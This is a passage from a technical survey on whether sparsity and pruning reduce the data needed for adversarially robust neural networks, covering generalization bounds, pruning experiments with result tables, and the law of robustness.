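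With one hidden layer of h units, the result is weaker. Let each unit's weights satisfy ‖wⱼ‖₁ ≤ W, let the output weights have L1 norm at most Λ, and let no input coordinate exceed M in absolute value. For ReLU units and sup-norm attacks, the bound is

A ≤ (WΛ(M + ε)/√n) × ( 1 + √(d(h + 1) log 36) ).

The L1 limit avoids a factor of √d that an L2 limit would add, but another factor of √d remains because the square root contains d(h + 1), which is close to the number of weights in the network. For d = 784, h = 100, n = 60,000, ε = 0.1 and W = Λ = M = 1, the bound is 2.4. This is weaker than the trivial bound, since no worst-case score in this class exceeds 1.1. Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on d and h is a problem, and they do not evaluate the bound on a trained network.

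They propose removing it by counting the patterns of active and inactive hidden units that the attacked examples produce. This version requires the attack's norm to be an Lr norm with 1 < r < ∞, so it does not cover sup-norm attacks. It also multiplies the bound by the number of ways different weights can group the training examples by pattern. Even with one hidden unit, if n inputs are spaced around a circle, rotating the weight vector produces on the order of n groupings, which more than cancels the 1/√n in the bound.

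### Deeper networks

*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* extends the direct approach to any number of layers. Its main idea is a way to compare the worst-case losses of two networks without knowing the worst attack on either. Suppose that f has its largest loss at x₁ and g has its largest loss at x₂, and that f's loss is the larger of the two. Since x₂ is the worst input for g, the loss of g at x₁ is no larger than at x₂. Therefore

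(f's loss at x₁) − (g's loss at x₂) ≤ (f's loss at x₁) − (g's loss at x₁).

The worst-case losses of two networks differ by at most the difference between their ordinary losses at some single allowed input. Networks with similar weights have similar outputs at every allowed input, so their worst-case losses are similar. A finite set of weight matrices that comes close to every allowed choice of weights therefore limits the covering number of the worst-case losses, which determines the complexity bound.

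This step brings the dimension back. Proofs for ordinary learning only have to approximate each layer's outputs on the fixed training inputs, which may take far fewer matrices than approximating the weights themselves. Under attack, the proof has to approximate every weight. Consider a network with l layers, and let Mⱼ limit the largest L1 norm of any unit's incoming weights in layer j. For a loss and activation functions that change no faster than their inputs, the bound is

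(24/√n) × (M + ε) × √(P log(3l)) × M₁M₂⋯Mₗ,

where P is the total number of weights and M is again the largest input coordinate. The first layer alone contributes d times its width to P. If the learner instead limits each layer's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights), sup-norm attacks add another factor of √d.

For the one-hidden-layer example above, this bound is about 40. It grows with d and h in the same way as the bound by Awasthi and colleagues, but its constant is about 17 times larger.

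Under these L1 limits, the paper's lower bound, which again comes from linear functions inside the class, has order (M + ε)M₁M₂⋯Mₗ/√n and contains no d. The true complexity could lie anywhere between this lower bound and the upper bound. It may therefore contain no power of d for L1-limited networks, but the two bounds don't prove this either way.

The upper bound applies to the true robust loss, and the paper evaluates it on trained networks using Frobenius norms. The experiments cover 88 VGG image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adversarial training used sup-norm attacks of radius 8/255. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained VGG-19 had a robust error of 0.02% on the training images and 58.92% on the test images. The bounds for the CIFAR-10 networks exceeded 10⁹. With the weights held fixed, the bound falls as 1/√n, so reducing it to 1 would take at least 10¹⁸ times as many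 training images.

The paper uses the bound mainly to explain differences between networks. The product of weight norms, divided by the margin, was larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training, and adversarially trained networks also generalized worse. Stronger weight decay reduced the norms and the generalization gap but made the training data harder to fit, and training failed completely at a weight decay of 0.01. These comparisons suggest that large weights are associated with poor robust generalization. They do not test sparsity, since a few large weights and many small ones can have the same Frobenius norm.

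### Compressing nearly sparse networks

Balda and colleagues use sparsity more directly. They replace a trained classifier with a simpler one from a finite set of N candidates, a strategy that Arora and colleagues had developed for ordinary learning. If the replacement changes the worst-case margin by at most γ on every training example, then with high probability

robust error of the replacement ≤ share of training examples on which the original's worst-case margin is at most γ + O(√(log N/n)).

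To keep N small, they need weights that a few large entries can approximate. They call w *effectively s̄-sparse* if

(Σⱼ √|wⱼ|)² ≤ s̄ ‖w‖₁.

If w has k nonzero entries of equal size, the smallest such s̄ is k. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on have an effective sparsity of at most 5.83 in any dimension, even though none is zero. Rescaling w changes its L1 norm but not its effective sparsity.

For a linear classifier with ‖w‖₁ = 1 and inputs between −1 and 1, the compression works as follows:

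1. Keep the s largest weights and set the rest to zero. The deleted weights have a total absolute value of at most s̄/(4s).
2. An attacked input has coordinates no larger than 1 + ε, so the worst-case score changes by at most (1 + ε)s̄/(4s). Choosing s of order (1 + ε)s̄/γ keeps this below γ.
3. Round the remaining weights to a grid. The logarithm of the number of possible results is then about s, up to logarithmic factors that include log d.

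The robust error of the compressed classifier therefore exceeds the training share by at most order

√( (1 + ε)s̄/(γn) ),

ignoring logarithms. With s̄ = 5.83 and ε = γ = 0.1, the inequality in step 2 guarantees that 17 weights are enough before rounding. For the halving weights above, four are enough.

Balda and colleagues conclude that an attack raises the required sample size only by a factor of 1 + ε. This comparison holds the margin γ fixed, but γ is measured after the attack. An attack of radius 0.1 lowers a pre-attack margin of 0.2 to 0.1, which doubles the bound's sample requirement on top of the factor of 1 + ε.

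For linear classifiers, the L1 theorem gives a bound without powers of d and needs no effective sparsity. It requires n to grow as 1/γ², while the compression bound requires s̄/γ, so compression gives the better rate only when s̄ is below about 1/γ. Balda and colleagues also try a random compression that does not assume effective sparsity, but it fails on some examples, and the resulting bound shrinks only as n^(−1/3). Arora and colleagues used random projections to avoid this problem, but these do not in general preserve the L1 norm that determines the effect of an attack.

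A network layer can multiply an error in its input by at most the largest L1 norm of any unit's incoming weights. Balda and colleagues therefore use this norm to measure the error in each weight matrix. They compress a matrix by first deleting the units with the smallest L1 norms and then keeping only the largest weights of each remaining unit. The first step works well if the sum of the units' L1 norms is at most s̄₂ times the largest one, where s̄₂ is small. They call this property *effective joint sparsity*. The second step works well if each unit's weights are effectively s̄₁-sparse. When the largest L1 norm is 1, the logarithm of the number of compressed matrices needed for an error of at most γ is of order s̄₁s̄₂/γ², up to logarithmic factors.

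Combining the layers gives a bound for deep networks that does not explicitly depend on the input dimension or the number of classes. It uses the true robust loss, but it applies to the compressed network instead of the trained one. For linear classifiers, requiring a training margin of 2γ instead of γ extends the guarantee to the original classifier. This works because the truncation error in step 2 is small for every input between −1 and 1, including new ones, so the original can fail only where the compressed classifier has a margin of at most γ.

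In a small MNIST experiment, Balda and colleagues found that their bound correlated with robust error. Adversarial training reduced the bound considerably, while ordinary training did not. Adversarial training also seemed to make the weight matrices sparser by both measures. This correlation supports the choice of sparsity measures, but it does not show how many fewer training examples a network needs when its weights are sparse.

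### Certificates for individual inputs

A network can also begin with a sparse linear step. In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) compare two ways to reduce an image to 100 to 200 numbers before classifying it. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the images vary most, and each direction usually involves nearly all the pixels. Sparse PCA limits each direction to a small share of the pixels, about 5% in their MNIST experiments.

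Write the reduction as z = Vx, where each row of V is one direction of length 1. If a linear classifier u·z + b follows, the whole model is still linear in x:

u·(Vx) + b = (Vᵀu)·x + b.

Its combined weights are Vᵀu, so by the identity for linear classifiers it keeps the correct label for every attack of radius below

y(u·Vx + b) / ‖Vᵀu‖₁.

This is a certificate for the input x. It is exact, because an attack of any larger radius can change the label.

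Sparse directions make the denominator easier to bound. A direction of length 1 with 39 nonzero entries has an L1 norm of at most √39, or about 6.2, compared with up to 28 for a direction that uses all 784 pixels. But a weighted sum of 100 sparse directions can still involve every pixel. Steunou and colleagues also note that sparsity increases the certified radius only for a given margin and does not guarantee a large margin.

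A certificate applies to one trained model and one input, and it does not bound the number of samples needed for robustness. Checking the certificate on many new images estimates that model's robust error, but the formula does not contain the number of training images, n, so it cannot predict how the error would change with n.

The experiments feed the reduced data into a network with two hidden layers, trained without adversarial examples, so the exact certificate no longer applies. Steunou and colleagues give a looser sensitivity bound for such networks and measure robustness by running attacks. On MNIST, under a one-step gradient attack of radius 0.1, accuracy was below 80% with PCA and above 95% with sparse PCA. At radius 0.2, it was near chance with PCA and about 70% with sparse PCA. Stronger iterative attacks widened the difference.

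Sparse PCA also did better at distinguishing aeroplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. Its advantage was slight against an attack that uses the model's outputs but not its gradients. Accuracy on unaltered images was nearly the same for both methods.

These results show that a sparse first step can make an ordinarily trained network harder to attack. Steunou and colleagues used only one training-set size for each task (60,000 digits and 10,000 photographs), so their experiments do not test whether sparse PCA needs fewer examples to reach a given robust error.

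## Do pruned networks need less data to become robust?

No published experiment appears to test this directly by training networks of several sparsities on training sets of several sizes and comparing their robust errors. Pruning a network (removing some of its weights) tends to narrow the robust generalization gap. But on a training set of fixed size, the best pruned networks are only about as robust as dense (unpruned) networks, and very heavy pruning makes networks less robust.

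### Ways to prune a network

A pruning method gives every weight a *mask* entry of 1 (keep) or 0 (remove). At 90% sparsity, one weight in ten remains. Pruning is hard sparsity applied to a whole network. Methods differ in when and how they choose the mask.

The standard pruning method deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values from a trained network, then trains the remaining weights further (fine-tuning).

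Small weights may still matter for robustness, so Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, chose which weights to keep by training against attacks. Their method gives each weight an importance score that starts out proportional to the weight. At each step, it keeps only the weights with the highest scores, attacks the resulting sparse network, and adjusts all the scores to reduce the loss, so a removed weight can return. The weights themselves stay fixed until fine-tuning. HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer, while a later method, HARP, also learns how much to remove from each one (Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*).

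A network can also be sparse from the start of adversarial training. Some methods pick the mask at random or after a short run of ordinary training, and keep it fixed. Others change it during adversarial training by regularly deleting the smallest weights and restoring missing ones whose gradients are large.

In a linear classifier, setting a weight to zero stops one pixel from affecting the output. In a convolutional network, each first-layer weight belongs to a small filter that the network applies at every position in the image, so even a filter with a single nonzero weight uses nearly every pixel. Pruning such a network therefore does not by itself reduce the number of pixels an attacker can exploit.

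### Fewer weights need not mean smaller norms

Deleting weights cannot raise their total L1 norm, but may lower it only a little. If the weights follow a Gaussian distribution, deleting the smallest half removes only about 20% of the L1 norm, and deleting the smallest 90% removes about 74%.

Fine-tuning can then undo the reduction. For example, a linear classifier might take 784 pixels, each of which adds 0.2 times its weight to the score for the right label. A score of 1 then requires an L1 norm of 5, however many pixels the classifier uses. It can have 784 weights of 0.0064 or, after pruning and fine-tuning, 78 weights of 0.064. An attack of radius 0.1 can lower the score by 0.5 in both cases. If the pixels that survive pruning add only 0.15 times their weight, fine-tuning has to raise the L1 norm to 6.7 to restore the score, and the same attack can lower it by 0.67.

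Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, prove a theorem that might seem to contradict this. They study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards, and let an attacker alter what the agent observes. Their theorem gives an upper bound on the expected reward that an attack can take away. The bound is proportional to the attack radius ε and to the product of the layers' weight norms, and deleting weights cannot increase any of these norms.

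The theorem guarantees only that the bound does not rise. An agent whose weights are all zero has a bound of zero, because it ignores its observations, but it may collect very little reward. The true effect of an attack can also grow while the bound falls. In the small network described earlier, two hidden units both compute max{0, x₁} and the output subtracts one from the other, so no attack can change the score. Deleting one of the two output weights lowers the product of norms from 2 to about 1.4, but it lets an attacker move the score by ε.

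Pedley and colleagues also point out that later training steps can enlarge the remaining weights, so the bound may rise again. In their experiments with simulated walking and running robots, moderate sparsity gave the best balance between ordinary reward and reward under attack. The best levels were around 30–50% for two robots and 50–70% for the third.

An older theorem about image classifiers has a similar limitation. In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) show that when they delete weights at random and leave the others unchanged, an upper bound on how fast the output can change falls as sparsity rises. But the perturbation radius a network tolerates on an input depends on the network's margin on that input divided by this rate of change, and deleting weights can also shrink the margin.

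### Sparse networks have smaller robust gaps

*Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) provides the most detailed evidence on the gap. Chen, Zhang and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the data), using sup-norm attacks of radius 8/255, and set aside a tenth of the training images to select the best checkpoint.

The table compares the dense network with several sparse ones and with smaller dense networks that have as few weights as the sparse ones. Robust Bird takes its mask from the early epochs of ordinary training. Flying Bird+ changes its mask throughout adversarial training. All figures are percentages or percentage points. Robust accuracies are for test images.

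| Network | Robust gap | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 38.8 | 51.1 | 43.6 |
| Small dense, as many weights as at 80% sparsity | 21.7 | 49.0 | 44.2 |
| Robust Bird, 80% sparse | 23.4 | 50.2 | 46.1 |
| Flying Bird+, 80% sparse | 23.9 | 51.7 | 47.5 |
| Small dense, as many weights as at 90% sparsity | 13.9 | 46.8 | 45.5 |
| Random mask, 90% sparse | 15.1 | 47.1 | 45.0 |
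| Robust Bird, 90% sparse | 16.6 | 49.1 | 46.6 |
| Flying Bird+, 90% sparse | 15.2 | 50.9 | 49.3 |

The network with the smallest gap between training and test accuracy also has the lowest accuracy at its best checkpoint. Most of the narrowing comes from a worse fit to the training images. If the gaps were measured at the end of training, as they appear to be, robust training accuracy is about 82% for the dense network and about 64% for Flying Bird+ at 90% sparsity. Lower training accuracy then accounts for 18 points of the 23.7-point reduction in the gap, and higher test accuracy accounts for the other 5.7.

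Even the 5.7-point gain disappears if training stops at each network's best checkpoint, where the dense network has 51.1% accuracy and the sparse one 50.9%. The best sparse result, 51.7% at 80% sparsity, is 0.6 points above the dense network. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so this difference could be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern on harder data sets. On CIFAR-100, Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity reduced the gap from 54.6 to 20.1 points and raised the final robust accuracy from 19.6% to 23.4%. The best checkpoint's robust accuracy was slightly lower, at 26.7% instead of 26.9%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gap fell from 36.8 to 13.2 points, while the best robust accuracy fell from 20.8% to 20.4%.

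Sparsity here mainly reduces robust overfitting. Early stopping does much the same for a dense network if some images are available to decide when to stop. Flying Bird+ prunes harder when the gap has widened in most of the recent epochs, so a small gap is partly by design. Its clearest advantage is that training at 90% sparsity took about 91% fewer arithmetic operations than training the dense network.

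The choice of connections matters. At 90% sparsity, Flying Bird+ had a best robust accuracy about 4 points higher than the random mask or the small dense network, so sparsity does more than reduce the number of weights. The comparison does not show whether sparsity also reduces the number of training images needed.

### Networks trained without attacks

The earliest experiments measured the robustness of ordinarily trained networks on a fixed training set. Guo and colleagues started with linear classifiers on MNIST and repeatedly deleted a third of the remaining weights, retraining each time. Under a one-step sup-norm attack of radius 0.1, sparser classifiers tended to be more accurate, until pruning began to reduce accuracy on unperturbed images. Robustness to L2 attacks stayed about the same or fell slightly. These results are consistent with the dual-norm rule, since sparsity limits the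 L1 norm of a weight vector relative to its L2 norm.

For neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, moderate pruning improved robustness to both kinds of attack, and excessive pruning reduced it. Sometimes robustness fell before ordinary accuracy did. A convolutional network with 99% of its weights removed had 67.9% accuracy under the one-step attack, compared with 78.9% for the dense version. A fully connected network with 98% of its weights removed had 38.2% accuracy under that attack, compared with 26.6% for its dense version, but smaller L2 changes were enough to fool it.

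Guo and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they penalized the outputs of hidden units instead of deleting weights. In the fully connected network, accuracy under attack rose from 28.6% to 39.9% as the share of inactive units feeding the last layer increased from 45% to 76%, then fell to 21.0% at 95%. All these accuracies may be too high, because a one-step attack can miss many changes to an image that would fool the network.

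Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026) report much larger gains in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, also without adversarial training. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on images in several styles and tested them on a style not used in training. Their method freezes the trained weights and learns which ones to keep, favouring those whose gradients have the same sign across the training styles. The table shows accuracy on PACS, a data set of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, under sup-norm attacks with 5 or 10 gradient steps.

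| Attack radius | Training styles, dense | Training styles, 80% sparse | New style, dense | New style, 80% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 96.2% | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| 0.5/255 | 81.0% | 91.4% | 61.7% | 75.9% |
| 2/255 | 35.5% | 69.3% | 24.4% | 46.2% |
| 8/255 | 5.7% | 12.4% | 4.4% | 4.1% |

The sparse network was far more robust at small radii. At 8/255, the usual radius in studies of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, both networks failed on nearly all images. The gains were smaller on OfficeHome, a data set with 65 classes, where accuracy at radius 2/255 rose from 19.1% to 34.5% on the training styles and ordinary accuracy fell by 3.7 points.

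Learning the mask also took 100,000 more training steps, which the dense network did not get, so part of the improvement may come from the extra training. Sazdar and colleagues hypothesize that weights tied to one style also make a network sensitive to attacks. Their results, like those of Guo and colleagues, show that pruning can make an ordinary network less fragile, but not that it reduces the data that adversarial training needs.

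### Adversarially trained networks on a fixed training set

Sehwag and colleagues found that sparsity reduces accuracy more under adversarial training than under ordinary training. They trained a small convolutional network with 460,000 weights from scratch at different sparsities. At 75% sparsity, its robust accuracy was 0.74 times that of the dense version at radius 8/255 and 0.79 times at radius 2/255. For networks trained and tested without an attack, the ratio was 0.92. Larger networks lost robustness more slowly as sparsity rose, but still faster than they lost ordinary accuracy.

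The method of choosing the mask makes a large difference. The table gives results for VGG-16, a network with 15.3 million weights, on CIFAR-10. The attack has radius 8/255 and uses 50 gradient steps from each of 10 starting points. The dense network's robust accuracy is 51.9%.

| Sparsity | Sparse from the start | Smallest weights deleted | Mask learned under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45.6% | 47.7% | 49.5% |
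| 95% | 42.3% | 45.2% | 48.7% |
| 99% | 24.6% | 34.1% | 41.7% |

Every sparse network is less robust than the dense one, and the networks that were sparse from the start are the least robust. The most robust sparse networks come from training all the weights and then removing most of them. This suggests that hard sparsity is not useful mainly as a limit on the class of models, because training within that limit from the start should then work well. Schmolli and colleagues had a similar problem with spiking networks, whose units communicate through brief pulses. They found adversarial training of very sparse spiking networks from scratch infeasible, so they copied the mask and weights from a conventional network that had been trained and then pruned.

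There were exceptions, such as a wide residual network whose robust accuracy on SVHN, a data set of house numbers, rose from 60.1% to 62.8% after HYDRA removed 90% of its weights. Deleting whole filters lowered robust accuracy much more than deleting single weights. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half of VGG-16's filters, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 51% to 38%, even with HYDRA.

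More recent methods have narrowed the difference between sparse and dense networks. In *S2AP*, Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several of them, building on a 2024 benchmark of adversarial pruning that three of the group co-wrote. S2AP adds a step to pruning methods that learn importance scores. Before each update, it shifts the scores in the direction that most increases the loss, then reduces the loss at that point. This favours masks that stay stable when the scores change slightly.

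The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks, at radius 8/255.

| Network (dense accuracy) | Method | 80% sparse | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (49.4%) | HYDRA | 47.6% | 46.8% | 43.0% | 36.1% |
| | HARP | 48.9% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 42.2% |
| | HARP with S2AP | 50.1% | 50.3% | 49.5% | 43.0% |
| VGG-16 (45.1%) | HYDRA | 44.6% | 43.1% | 40.8% | 33.2% |
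| | HARP | 45.2% | 45.5% | 44.7% | 41.4% |
| | HARP with S2AP | 45.9% | 46.3% | 45.7% | 42.0% |
| WideResNet-28-4 (50.1%) | HYDRA | 50.2% | 50.2% | 49.2% | 42.3% |
| | HARP | 50.1% | 50.5% | 50.6% | 44.7% |
| | HARP with S2AP | 51.3% | 51.8% | 51.0% | 44.9% |

HARP stays within about 1 point of the dense network up to 95% sparsity on all three architectures, then loses 4 to 7 points at 99%. HYDRA matches it only on the WideResNet, and only up to 90%.

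With S2AP, some sparse networks do better than the dense ones, by up to 1.7 points. We can't credit this to sparsity, because the training differs. The dense networks trained for 100 epochs, while the pruned ones had 20 more epochs of mask selection and 100 more of fine-tuning. S2AP also fine-tunes against small worst-case changes to the weights, which can make dense networks more robust too. A fair comparison would give a dense network the same additional training.

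Results on other data sets vary more. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's robust accuracy fell from 36.8% to 33.0% when HARP removed 80% of the weights, and to 24.1% when it removed 90%. On SVHN, HARP pruning made VGG-16 more robust at every sparsity tested, with a gain of 3.5 points at 90% and 95%. The WideResNet lost about 6 to 12 points on the same data.

Piras and colleagues also report a "robust generalization gap", but they mean the difference between ordinary and robust accuracy, so their gap figures are not comparable with those of Chen and colleagues.

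### When the amount of data varies

Sehwag and colleagues pruned VGG-16 to 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10, using anywhere from ten training images to all 50,000 to choose the mask and leaving the other steps of their method unchanged. With few images, this worked hardly better than deleting the smallest weights. From about 5,000 images on, more data made the final network substantially more robust. These results suggest that finding a good mask can use up some of the data that sparsity might save. In the Gaussian problem with sparse means, too, much of the data went into finding the useful coordinates.

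Choosing a mask can achieve much of what training does. Sehwag and colleagues took a VGG-16 trained without attacks, whose robust accuracy was 0%, and raised that to 43.5% by searching for the best half of its weights to keep, without changing their values. A learned mask also adds to the model's complexity. Specifying which 1% of 15.3 million weights to keep takes about 1.2 million bits, not counting the bits for their values. Compression bounds have to include these bits, so a network at 99% sparsity is more complex than its 153,000 remaining weights suggest.

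Two other sets of results in the HYDRA paper come closest to comparing training-set sizes. In one, Sehwag and colleagues added 500,000 automatically labelled images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. In the other, they started from an earlier group's networks, apparently trained without the extra images. Both use VGG-16 and pruning masks learned through adversarial training.

| Sparsity | Robust accuracy, with 500,000 extra images | Robust accuracy, apparently without them |
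|---|---|---|
| Dense | 51.9% | 44.2% |
| 90% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| 95% | 48.7% | 44.7% |
| 99% | 41.7% | 37.9% |

Removing 90% of the weights lowers the score by 2.4 points with the extra images and raises it by 0.9 points without them. We would expect this pattern if sparsity helped most when data are scarce. But the two columns also differ in the adversarial training method and in the dense networks that were pruned, and either could explain the difference. The 0.9-point gain is also small compared with the 7.7-point gap between the two dense networks.

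A direct test would use one architecture and one training method. It would train networks at each sparsity on, for example, 5,000, 15,000 and 50,000 images, and compare how many images each sparsity needs to reach the same robust accuracy. Every run would have to stop at its best checkpoint. Otherwise the dense networks would lose several points of robust accuracy to robust overfitting, and sparsity would seem to reduce the data needed even though early stopping could do the same.

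## Does robustness require many parameters?

A model needs many parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly, but not always to have a low robust error on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke proved the first result, the *law of robustness*, in 2021. It is the main theoretical argument against enforced sparsity, because pruning removes parameters.

### The law and its proof

The law measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most a model's output can change per unit of L2 distance between two inputs. Let σ² be the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label once the input is known. No model can have a mean squared error below σ² on new data, but it can on the training data if it memorizes noise. Under the law, a model with p parameters and a training error of at most σ² − τ has, up to a logarithmic factor,

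L ≥ constant × τ√(nd/p).

The proof has three steps:

1. Split each label into its average for that input and a noise term zᵢ. Expanding the squared error shows that a model f can get τ below the noise level only if the average of zᵢf(xᵢ) is at least about τ/2. The model's outputs must therefore correlate with the noise.
2. The law assumes *isoperimetry*, which makes smooth functions nearly constant in high dimensions. For most inputs, f(x) stays within about L√(c/d) of its average, where the constant c depends on the data. For a function fixed in advance, the correlation with the noise is then typically only about L√(c/(nd)). The chance that it reaches τ/2 is around exp(−τ²nd/(cL²)), ignoring constants in the exponent.
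3. Rounding the p parameters to a fine grid leaves about exp(pA) different functions, where A is a logarithmic cost per parameter. One of them can succeed only if pA is at least of order τ²nd/(cL²), and solving for L gives the law.

For example, take 60,000 Gaussian inputs with 784 coordinates and L2 norms around 1, and give each a random label of +1 or −1. Then σ² = 1, and a perfect fit has τ = 1. Without constants and logarithms, the law gives:

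| Parameters | Smallest possible L |
|---|---|
| 60,000 (one per example) | 28 |
| 1 million | 6.9 |
| 47 million (784 per example) | 1 |

These figures show only how L scales. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves a version with explicit constants, L ≥ (τ/512)√(nd/(cQ)), where Q is pA plus a small term for the failure probability. With 60,000 parameters, this lower bound is less than 0.03, which is weaker than the L of about 1.4 that any perfect fit already needs because inputs with opposite labels are typically √2 apart.

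### Which data and networks the law covers

The factor √d comes from isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) proved a bound of order τ√(n/p) for arbitrary bounded data in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*. For 60,000 parameters, this bound is 1 instead of 28. It is unclear how close real images come to isoperimetry.

Peter relaxes the original assumptions one at a time. The law holds at the same rate for data with heavier, exponential tails if n is large enough relative to Q. For mixtures of several kinds of data, the law uses the average of their constants c instead of the largest. It also holds for models with several outputs and for inputs that form a Markov chain, where each depends on the previous one.

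The original law also requires parameters of moderate size. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved that the law holds for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, whatever the size of their weights. With m hidden units, L is at least of order τ√(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor. This matches the general law, since each unit has about d parameters. The proof counts the distinct flat boundaries where the network's slope changes, so units that share a boundary count only once. For well-separated points in high dimensions, Shmalo also constructs a network with 2n hidden units that fits every label and keeps L bounded.

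But having many parameters does not always make a model robust. Bombari and colleagues showed in 2023 that random-feature models, which train only the last layer, can stay fragile no matter how many parameters they have.

### Counting only the active weights

The following calculation adapts Peter's bound to hard sparsity. Suppose that at most k of a network's p weights are nonzero. There are at most (ep/k)^k ways to choose which ones, so the number of functions in step 3 falls from exp(pA) to about

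exp( k[A + log(ep/k)] ).

The floor on L is therefore of order τ√(nd/(k[A + log(ep/k)])). The active weights k replace p, at a logarithmic cost for choosing them.

The VGG-16 network in the HYDRA experiments has 15.3 million weights, of which 153,000 remain at 99% sparsity. If A = 10, the mask adds 5.6 to the contribution of each remaining weight. Pruning then raises the floor by a factor of 8, whereas a mask fixed before seeing the data would raise it by a factor of 10.

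Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, note that Bubeck and Sellke's paper already contains a worst-case bound of this kind. They refine it by using an effective parameter count, which is the number of active weights times a logarithm, plus the mutual information between the mask and the training set. A random mask adds nothing to this count because it is independent of the data, while a mask learned through training can add up to the full k log(ep/k).

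In their experiments, networks pruned during or after training memorized more noisy examples than equally sparse networks pruned before training. This supports the idea that a learned mask adds capacity, but the experiments did not test robustness to attacks. The law also seems too weak to explain why HYDRA's learned masks gave much higher robust accuracy at 99% sparsity than training a sparse network from the start. In the calculation above, a learned mask lowers the floor on L by only about a fifth.

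### What the law does not rule out

The law does not apply to a sparse model that doesn't fit the label noise. Suppose the label is the sign of the first coordinate, flipped at random 10% of the time. A classifier that uses only that coordinate gets about 10% of the training labels wrong, so the law places no limit on its robustness. A model needs many parameters to stay smooth only if it also memorizes the flipped labels.

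The law also does not give the number of samples needed to learn robustly. Its lower bound on L rises with n because a larger number of noisy labels is harder to memorize smoothly, whereas more data usually makes a robust rule easier to learn.

As with linear classifiers, a model's largest sensitivity to sup-norm changes lies between L and √d L. The law's lower bound on L therefore also applies to sup-norm sensitivity, but a model with a small L can still be very sensitive to sup-norm attacks.

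Robust memorization can require a large network even without label noise. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, study how large a ReLU network must be to fit n training points and give the same answer everywhere within some radius of each. At very small radii, about √n parameters are enough, as in ordinary memorization. When the radius of a sup-norm attack is more than half the largest possible, some data sets require at least min{n − 1, d} units in the first layer.

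For MNIST-sized inputs, the required width is 784 units. A dense layer of this width has about 615,000 weights, but meeting the width requirement alone takes only one nonzero weight per unit. Kim and colleagues find that the required number of nonzero weights also grows with the radius. Their results concern worst-case training sets and do not bound the error on new inputs.

### Smooth memorization can generalize badly

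*Does Order Matter* connects the law to the robust generalization gap for squared loss and L2 attacks of radius ρ. Such an attack can change a prediction by at most Lρ, so

robust training loss ≤ (√(ordinary training loss) + Lρ)².

The robust loss on new data is at least σ², so the gap is at least σ² minus the right-hand side. In the random-label example, a perfect fit with L = 7 has a gap of at least 0.51 at ρ = 0.1, and one with L = 2 has a gap of at least 0.96. Enough parameters can make a perfect fit smoother, and therefore more robust on the training data, but neither model can do better on new data than always predicting zero. The smoother model therefore has the larger guaranteed gap.

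The paper then considers all functions with Lipschitz constant at most L. The highest and lowest values that such a function takes within radius ρ of an input are themselves functions of the input with Lipschitz constant at most L. The worst squared loss is the larger of the losses at these two values, so an attack at most doubles the bound on the complexity of the losses. Fitting below the noise level therefore requires L of order n^(1/d), as it does without an attack. For n = 60,000 and d = 784, n^(1/d) is 1.014, so this requirement hardly constrains L.

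A second theorem covers only functions whose robust losses on new data have a mean square of at most r. If the inputs lie in a region of diameter D, then

L ≥ Δ / (2ρ√(σ² − τ) + 2CDn^(−1/d) + ρ√Δ),

where Δ is τ − 2Cn^(−1/d) − 2C√(r/n), minus a term for an unlucky sample, and C depends only on d. This bound depends on the attack radius, but it gives information only if Δ is positive. With C = 1, that would take more than 2^784 examples at d = 784.

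Neither theorem contains the number of parameters, so neither can show whether sparsity helps or hurts. The paper reports no experiments.

### From regression to classifiers

The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of robustness for classifiers because, like the L1 norm, it depends on the scale of the score. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses *class stability* S, the average L2 distance from an input to the nearest input with a different predicted label.

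Their main theorem covers a finite set of classifiers and isoperimetric inputs. Let p be the logarithm of the number of classifiers, which plays the role of the parameter count, and assume that p ≥ n. Suppose that every classifier in the set has an error of at least R\* on new data, with R\* ≥ τ. For large enough n, and under mild conditions on the shape of the classes, any classifier with a training error of at most R\* − τ has, with high probability,

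S < max{ (3K/τ)√(cp/(nd)), √((8c/d) log(6K/τ)) },

where K is a constant. When p is close to n, the average distance is therefore at most of order 1/√d. Keeping it constant as d grows takes p of order nd, as in regression. For sparse networks, k[A + log(ep/k)] can again replace p, provided that it is at least n.

For infinite classes, von Berg and colleagues assume the classifier is the sign of a Lipschitz score g and prove a similar limit on the average of |g(x)| divided by g's Lipschitz constant. This ratio can be smaller than S, so the true average distance may exceed the limit.

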